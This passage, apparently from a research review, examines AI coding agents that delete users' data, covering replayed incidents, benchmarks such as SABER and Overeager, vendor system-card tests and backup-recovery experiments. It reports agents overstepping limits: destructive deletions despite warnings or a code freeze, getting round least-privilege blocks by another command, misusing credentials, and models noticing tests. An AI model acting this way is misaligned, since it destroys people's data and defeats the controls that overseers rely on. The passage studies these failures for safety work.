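| Safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

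The last three rows cover only the rebuilds that had a rule or a safe method, so small differences between those rows and the notes mean little. The differences among the notes are large, though. A neutral note had almost no effect, so the full warning must have helped because of its content.

The bare fact helped much less than the full warning, which complicates the belief test. The bare fact corrects the believed state, *s′*, while the consequence stated in the full warning gives the command's effect, *E(a, s)*. An agent can apparently have the right facts in its input and still fail to work out what its command will do.

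Transcripts of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash support this. According to a model that judged the transcripts, in 64 sessions the agent received output that revealed the hazard before it did any harm, but never named the hazard in its own text. In 15 sessions, it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

Warnings like these are hard to produce in practice because somebody has to know about the hazard first. The researchers knew because their builders had put it there. A harness could generate some warnings automatically, for instance by listing the resources that `terraform destroy` is about to delete, but it couldn't easily generate one for a test suite whose setup script nobody has read.

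### Choosing the harmful step again

The researchers also looked for a cause in each of the 208 harmful sessions described earlier. At the harmful step, the same model chose its action again five times with nothing changed and five times under each of several edits. An edit counted as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note in the same place did not.

| Finding | Sessions |
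|---|---|
| The task asked for the step: removing the request or its pressure halved the harm | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard: a warning, early or late, halved the harm | 53 |
| The agent needed the rule from the user: repeating it halved the harm | 32 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway: no edit halved the harm, not even a warning just before the step | 42 |
| Rare slip: the model usually chose a harmless step the second time | 14 |

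A session can appear in more than one of the first three rows. At least one edit worked in 118 sessions. In 94 of those, the agent's task included the step, the agent had never seen the hazard, or both. Another 34 sessions fit none of the study's categories.

The 53 sessions are the clearest evidence for false or missing beliefs. The 63 show that when a request leads directly to a harmful command, rewording the request can prevent the harm even if the agent learns nothing new about the computer. The three tests don't cover this. Repeating a rule helped in 32 sessions here, although it had little effect in the whole-session experiment, so rules can help but often aren't enough.

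The 42 sessions remain the best candidates for the fourth possibility, but the model may not have understood the warning that failed to change its choice. The system card for Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, gives more direct evidence. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal and, according to its analysis of the model's internal activity, is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

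All the edits changed what the model read, so they could not test permission settings, but some other runs did. In one set, a simulated user had to confirm consequential actions and approved only those that the task asked for. Each of the five models ran 27 sessions, and none caused harm. With this requirement, GPT-5.6-luna finished the task in only 7 of its sessions, while the other four models finished it in most of theirs. The simulated user never grew less careful, as Anthropic's paid testers did, so real approval prompts would probably prevent much less harm.

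### The incidents that did not repeat

The strongest counter-evidence comes from real products. The researchers ran ten of the rebuilt incidents in OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both unattended and with approval prompts off. In all three sessions of one incident, each product deleted files after copying empty iCloud placeholders. Neither product caused any harm in its 27 sessions of the other nine incidents.

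Those nine included the Replit deletion, where both agents stopped to ask permission because of the freeze, and the `terraform destroy` command with an old state file. The agents finished at least two-thirds of the tasks in the control versions, so inaction alone doesn't explain why they were safe. In the iCloud case, the empty placeholders passed the check the user had specified, so the agents had reason to think the copies were good.

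These results make it harder to claim that any agent in the same situation would delete the data. But each incident had only three sessions, and an agent that makes a mistake one time in four would avoid it in all three 42% of the time. The ten incidents also did not include the recursive deletion through links that GPT-5.6-luna repeated every time.

Stronger models are a more likely explanation for the good results than the products' own safeguards. The same two models did almost as well in the researchers' simple harness as in the products, causing harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions. In that harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in four of the ten incidents.

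The Kiro deletion did not repeat either. Neither product deleted the environment in the rebuilt version. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete it in 30 repeat sessions, though the true rate for that rebuild and model could still be as high as 11%. A second version, set in a simulated cloud, never reproduced the deletion with any model, even after the researchers tried to repair it. The published accounts describe what Kiro did but little of what led to it, so the builder had to guess the rest. The failure to reproduce the deletion therefore doesn't favor either Amazon's account or the Financial Times's.

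### SABER and the Overeager study

Two other studies from 2026 tested agents on ordinary requests that leave room for a harmful shortcut. Because neither started from particular incidents, they can cover far more situations, but they can't be used to determine what caused any real deletion.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated project folders. In 186 tasks there was no attacker, but the agent could choose between a safe method and a risky one, such as fixing one table or resetting the whole database. In another 241, a comment, settings file or other part of the project indicated that the obvious action would be unsafe. The remaining 289 contained hidden malicious instructions.

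Claude Opus 4.6 violated a safety rule least often, in 54.7% of the runs that counted, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 84.7%. The average was 68.3% for tasks with a risky shortcut and 82.5%, the highest rate, for tasks with a warning in the project. But the agent had to find the warning itself, so that rate includes both agents that ignored the warning and agents that never read it. Separating the two requires an experiment that puts the warning directly in front of the agent, as ROGUE-AI did.

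Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the model failed at the task or refused without good reason, so that a model can't score well by being useless. With those runs included, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 47%. The rate also covers violations that destroy nothing, such as leaking information or giving every user access to a file.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often agents go beyond a harmless request. In one test, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds rubbish, project files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. In one run, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

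The study covers 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs, using four products and six models with the approval gate off. The three models that ran in every product overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and in 0.2% to 4.5% in OpenHands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands's lower rates to the fact that it asks before continuing. OpenHands still completed about as many tasks as the other products.

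Changing the harness matters when the new one gives the agent a reason to stop. SABER's average rate hardly changed (68% to 71%) when Hu and colleagues ran 100 of its tasks in three different harnesses, probably because all three ran whatever the model proposed.

Qu and colleagues also tested the wording of the request, using 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether they included a statement of what the user consented to. Removing the statement raised the rate in Claude Code from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with the Chinese model GLM-4.6. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied in other ways, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Telling an agent what it may touch probably helps, but the smaller figure is a better guide to how much.

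The choice of scenarios can change the reported rate even when the definition of the failure stays the same. *SNARE*, a 2026 follow-up that generated scenarios to provoke the failure, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs, compared with an average of 10.8% in the Overeager study.

### Bug reports and vendors' own tests

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 user-reported GitHub issues about coding tools and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that didn't affect safety. They used the remaining 547 safety failures, along with 185 research papers, to identify 33 types of risk. The 547 are about 3% of the issues, but this isn't a failure rate for agents, because users don't generally file issues about sessions that go well.

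Vendors can test their models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which a model has to complete a task without overwriting the user's changes and data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly worse than the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored only 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. OpenAI had previously relied on extra cautionary instructions to prevent overwrites, but it trained the caution into GPT-5.6 instead. A test for overwriting files might easily miss the model's mistake with the `$HOME` variable, which The Decoder reports in "a handful" of cases.

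OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two more tests. The first placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra took none. When given OpenAI's usual instructions about when to ask for confirmation, neither model took any destructive actions.

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to Codex and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo the final turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 0.135% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra. The published examples for GPT-6 Astra involve misused credentials and bypassed controls, not deletions. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8%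 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's rate was still lower when OpenAI excluded those cases, but a model's written reasoning may not reveal every case of test awareness.

### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the spread comes from comparing different models, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results alone range from zero to 25% across several of these tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted as a failure | Where the tasks came from | Rate |
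|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | The harm in the original report | Incidents in which an agent had already failed | 25% |
| Overwriting test | Overwriting the user's changes or data | Tasks with data placed in the way | 17% |
| Simulated workplaces, without confirmation instructions | A destructive action | Tasks designed to be confusing | 2.9% |
| Simulated workplaces, with confirmation instructions | A destructive action | The same kind of tasks | 0.0% |
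| Replayed Codex tasks | Any severe misbehavior | Ordinary work at OpenAI | 0.135% |

The failure rate is highest where researchers selected situations that had already gone wrong, and very low in ordinary work, where most tasks contain nothing dangerous. Studies also define failure differently. SABER counts a risky change to file permissions, while ROGUE-AI counts its rebuilt deletions only if the data is gone. These different definitions probably explain part of why Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the Overeager runs but caused harm in only 3 of 30 sessions with rebuilt incidents.

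The replayed tasks give the closest estimate of the risk a working developer faces. At a rate of 0.135%, GPT-5.6 Sol would do something severe about once in 740 tasks, or roughly every seven weeks for someone who gives it 20 tasks each working day. Most of those events might not be deletions, and OpenAI's engineers may give their agents unusual access and work. But even this low rate would produce regular incidents across a large number of users.

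## What decided whether the data came back

Agents will sometimes delete the wrong thing, so it matters a lot whether anyone can restore it. How dangerous the command looked had little to do with whether the data came back. Lemkin got a live database back after an agent emptied it, but Gupta never got back the files an agent was moving into a folder, even though moving files sounds much less dangerous.

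### Who held the surviving copy

| Case | What restored the data | Who controlled it | Could the agent have destroyed it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A rollback to an earlier checkpoint | Replit, though Lemkin could start it | Apparently not, although the agent said it had |
| DataTalks.Club | A snapshot inside Amazon's cloud that customers can't see | Amazon | No, but it did delete the snapshots the customer could see |
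| PocketOS | Railway's own backups | Railway | Not with the request it sent |
| Google Antigravity | Copies of most files on another drive | The user | Yes, if that drive was connected |
| Gemini CLI | Nothing | Nobody | There was no known copy |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | Nothing known | Nobody known | There was no known copy |
| Claude Code, 48,218 files | Nothing known | The developer, who had no remote backup | It did damage the project's Git history |
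| Amazon Kiro | Unknown, though the service resumed | Amazon | Unknown |

Kaya and colleagues point out that in the first three cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

DataTalks.Club nearly lost its data permanently. Amazon's database service took a snapshot every night at 2 AM, so Grigorev expected to find one. The event log listed it, but he couldn't open it. Grigorev writes on alexeyondata that Amazon's support staff told him the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database. They then found a copy on their side and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev had not known about this copy, so the recovery was partly luck. If the copy was the nightly snapshot, it would have lacked about 21 hours of submissions, though Grigorev mentions no gap.

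PocketOS's own backups seemed to disappear along with its database. Abdelwahab writes that the request triggered a deletion of everything attached to the volume, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, while Kaya and colleagues say the agent deleted them. Railway still restored the data. Abdelwahab says the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who have not scheduled their own.

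Another Railway customer had used the same request 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) recounts that two volumes were in conflict and the customer deleted the one that held the production data. The customer asked whether Railway had an internal copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread later closed automatically. If Railway's disaster backups covered that volume too, recovery may have depended on whether somebody at Railway looked for a copy.

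### The same mistakes with and without a backup

Kaya and colleagues tested recovery in an experiment whose hypotheses and decision rules they had registered in advance. In the first part, a script rather than an AI made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or running a staging cleanup on production, in PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers marked every 50th production record as protected and checked whether those records survived.

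Without a backup, the choice of database affected recovery from only one mistake, deleting a table inside a transaction. A transaction is a group of changes that the user can cancel before they become permanent. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table when the script canceled the transaction. MySQL and MariaDB couldn't restore it because they make the open transaction permanent before deleting a table, which leaves no transaction to cancel.

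The researchers then set up a minimum backup for each database, using the vendor's documented tools. Permanent losses fell from 68 to zero. This confirms that the vendors' instructions work, but it doesn't show how often backups save data in practice, because each backup was fresh and nobody had added records between the backup and the mistake. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the records did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

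The same part of the study compared two ways to block mistakes. One used least-privilege accounts, which could change rows but not delete tables or alter their structure. The other used a denylist, which checked the text of each command. The table covers the mistakes that would otherwise have caused permanent loss on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB.

| Kind of mistake | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the denylist |
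|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table or other object | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Changing many rows | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Changing the structure | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Deleting a table with an administrator's login | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Running the staging cleanup on production | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping everything | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wording chosen to get past a denylist | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
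| Deleting a table inside a transaction | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The denylist did better than least privilege in three classes, worse in one, and the same in the other five. This overstates how well the denylist works, because the researchers wrote it in the same week as the test mistakes. For example, it scored perfectly on changing many rows because it has a rule against updates with no condition, and the test mistakes were updates with no condition. Least privilege had a similar advantage on structural changes, because it forbids all of them.

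Neither method stopped a cleanup meant for staging from running on production, because the account had permission to delete those rows and the command looked ordinary. The same kind of mistaken belief about the target led to several of the real deletions. The minimum backup restored the deleted rows on every database.

### Small models on nine databases

In the second part, agents did ordinary tasks on nine databases with no prepared backup. The researchers used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their main results come from four of them. They ran 432 trials on each database with its default settings. After a loss, they checked whether the database's own features could undo it.

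| Database | Trials with a loss at first | Trials with a permanent loss | Trials with a permanent loss of original records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 |

Agents did about as much initial damage on Cassandra as on PostgreSQL, but Cassandra, unlike PostgreSQL, takes a snapshot by default before anyone deletes or empties a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes but has no documented way to undo emptying a table or deleting rows.

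The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. The share of trials with permanent data loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models, and from zero to about 15% across the databases. So there is little reason to switch to Cassandra to protect data from an agent, especially since a routine backup would give PostgreSQL or MySQL similar protection.

Least-privilege accounts had mixed results with live agents, partly because some agents found another way to do the same thing. In a task about freeing disk space, the database blocked the agent from emptying or deleting a table, and the agent then deleted rows from that table in a later command. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

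The study also included a code freeze. The user said not to change anything until Monday and asked only how many production orders customers had canceled. No agent wrote to the database in any of the 612 trials. This is reassuring for very simple requests, but it is weak evidence about the Replit case, because Lemkin's agent was building and repairing an app, while a question about canceled orders gives an agent no reason to change anything. A better test would give the agent a fault to fix and a freeze that forbids the obvious repair.

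In more than half of the trials with permanent losses (215 of 392), the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which is why the last column of the table is so much lower for most databases. In 154 of those trials, the user had told the agent to remove everything except five listed tables, and the backup was not on the list. In the other 61, the agent was trying to free disk space. The original orders survived, so these losses are less serious than they look, but they would leave a company unprotected against the next mistake. They also show why a backup shouldn't be stored where the same account can delete both it and the original.

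Some figures depend on how the researchers set up the databases. MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, which can help rebuild lost data. The researchers loaded the records with logging off and cleared the log before each trial, so more data might have been recoverable on a normal MySQL server. Their Valkey setup also made the mix-ups with staging described earlier much more likely.

The zero for Cassandra comes from a recovery test that the researchers added after seeing the first results and ran seconds after each mistake. Commercial agents with larger models might also make different mistakes. Kaya and colleagues build a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and their team sells a related product. They disclosed this in advance and sent the draft to every vendor, and none reported a factual error.

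### When restoring a copy destroys newer work

Restoring a backup can cause a second loss, even if the backup is complete. Suppose the agent wrongly rewrites a paragraph in the shop's price list at 10:00, and a colleague adds a paragraph about delivery at 10:30. At 11:00 the developer notices the agent's mistake and restores the copy from 9:59, which undoes the mistake but also deletes the colleague's paragraph.

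In the notation used earlier, let *s₀* be the file before the mistake, *a* the agent's edit and *b* the colleague's. The file at 11:00 is *E(b, E(a, s₀))*. Restoring the copy gives *s₀*, but the developer wants *E(b, s₀)*, the file with the colleague's edit but not the agent's.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to recover a file in this situation. The first restores the whole saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third is a three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from later ones. They tried each method on four small text files and got the same results on all four.

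| Later change | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Recovers the file | Recovers the file | Recovers the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Leaving the file alone means a person has to fix the agent's mistake, which is slower, but nothing else disappears in the meantime.

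Git and SQLite had similar problems. In the Git test, the agent made a commit, a contributor added another, and the harness then ran an undo that steps back by one commit. This removed the contributor's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. In the SQLite test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed the new row but returned the database to its original state, so a check against that state would have reported a perfect recovery.

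A more selective undo worked better. When the agent had changed one value in SQLite, the harness reversed the change only if that row still held the agent's value. This preserved later edits to that row or to others. Waghmare and Sufi used tiny test files and made the edits one at a time, so they did not test edits made during the recovery.

Hosting companies can make it easier to recover only the lost data. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes how to rebuild a database as it was at a chosen moment, in a second database beside the live one, so the customer can copy back only the missing rows. This works only for moments after the customer turned the feature on. Restoring an ordinary Railway backup replaces the live data and removes any newer backups, though the replaced volume remains available.

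### Why a label has to take account of backups

Whether a command is reversible depends on the setup it runs in, so a label that doesn't account for backups can be too strict or too lenient. A rule that labels every table deletion irreversible would be wrong on Cassandra with its default snapshots, and the agent would interrupt the user over something they could undo. A harness that checked only whether DataTalks.Club had nightly snapshots might have labeled the deletion recoverable, even though the same request deleted those snapshots.

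A command that sounds more destructive than another can carry less risk of permanent loss. `TRUNCATE` empties a whole table, while `UPDATE` changes only the rows that match a condition. Across both permission setups on Cassandra, agents caused a loss in 83 trials, and snapshots restored the data in 82 of them. The one permanent loss came from an `UPDATE`, for which Cassandra takes no snapshot.

A deletion correctly labelled recoverable can also become permanent before anyone notices. A deleted ClickHouse table, for example, is recoverable for eight minutes. At the analytics company Qlik, apps more than 45 minutes old remain recoverable for 14 days after deletion, while newer ones are permanently deleted at once, according to its *App deletion lifecycle events and soft-delete recovery*. Even a recovered app loses its notes, tags and data alerts, so the harness would need to know both the app's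 age and whether anyone needs the data that would be lost.

Waghmare and Sufi's classifier lets an operator raise or lower a command's class for a particular setup, with a recorded reason. For a database, that reason should include how old the newest backup is, who can restore it and whether the agent's account can delete it. Somebody also has to check that the backup works. Grigorev now has a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query on it and keeps it ready as a replacement. Grigorev also keeps backups outside Terraform, so `terraform destroy` no longer removes every copy.

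### Delaying the deletion

A company can also make more commands reversible, so that a wrong label does less harm. With delayed deletion, the system accepts the request but keeps the data for a set period. AWS offers something similar for storage volumes, and its *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* explains how to restore them.

In August 2025, Railway introduced a 48-hour delay before a deleted volume was permanently removed. Until then, according to Railway (2025), deletion was final. But the delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. A program that sent `volumeDelete` directly still deleted the data immediately, as the agent at PocketOS did. After that incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for those requests. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of attached backups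 too.

With a two-day recovery period, the owner could still get the volume back if an agent sent the same command, with the same label and the same overly powerful token. Nobody has to recognize the request as dangerous beforehand. Scripts also keep running, whereas the confirmations Crane proposed would stop them.

The change also made old descriptions of the request wrong. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* had warned that the request would permanently delete the volume and its data. That was true when the agent at PocketOS sent the request, but a harness that copied its label from that warning would have been too strict a week later.

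Railway's staff and documentation have also given conflicting accounts of what the delay covers. *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) describes how a customer removing empty projects from the command line in June 2026 accidentally deleted a live one. Railway's support replied that deletions from the command line were still immediate and permanent, and that the customer had no backups. But Abdelwahab had written in April that "all deletes" now had the delay, and the help text in version 5.7.0 of Railway's command-line program describes project deletion as "scheduled". The changelog mentions only volumes, so whole projects may have remained an exception, or the support reply may have been out of date.

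Delayed deletion can also confuse someone who checks the result. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway kept confirming a deletion while the volume stayed in the list. Thinking this was a fault, meirelon tried several more times before learning that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. An agent that checks its work could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. meirelon suggested that Railway instead tell users that the volume is queued for deletion and will be kept for 48 hours, which would also help agents.

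The delay applies only to deleting a volume, so it doesn't protect against an agent that deletes rows or tables inside the database. The service also stays down until someone restores the volume, which must happen within 48 hours. Railway's backup guide therefore recommends regular exports to separate storage. According to the guide, this is the only one of its three backup methods that survives the deletion of a volume or project. The guide's example creates that storage in the same Railway project, where an agent with an account-wide token like the one at PocketOS might be able to delete it too. The guide also allows storage with another company, which is safer if the agent can't find the password.
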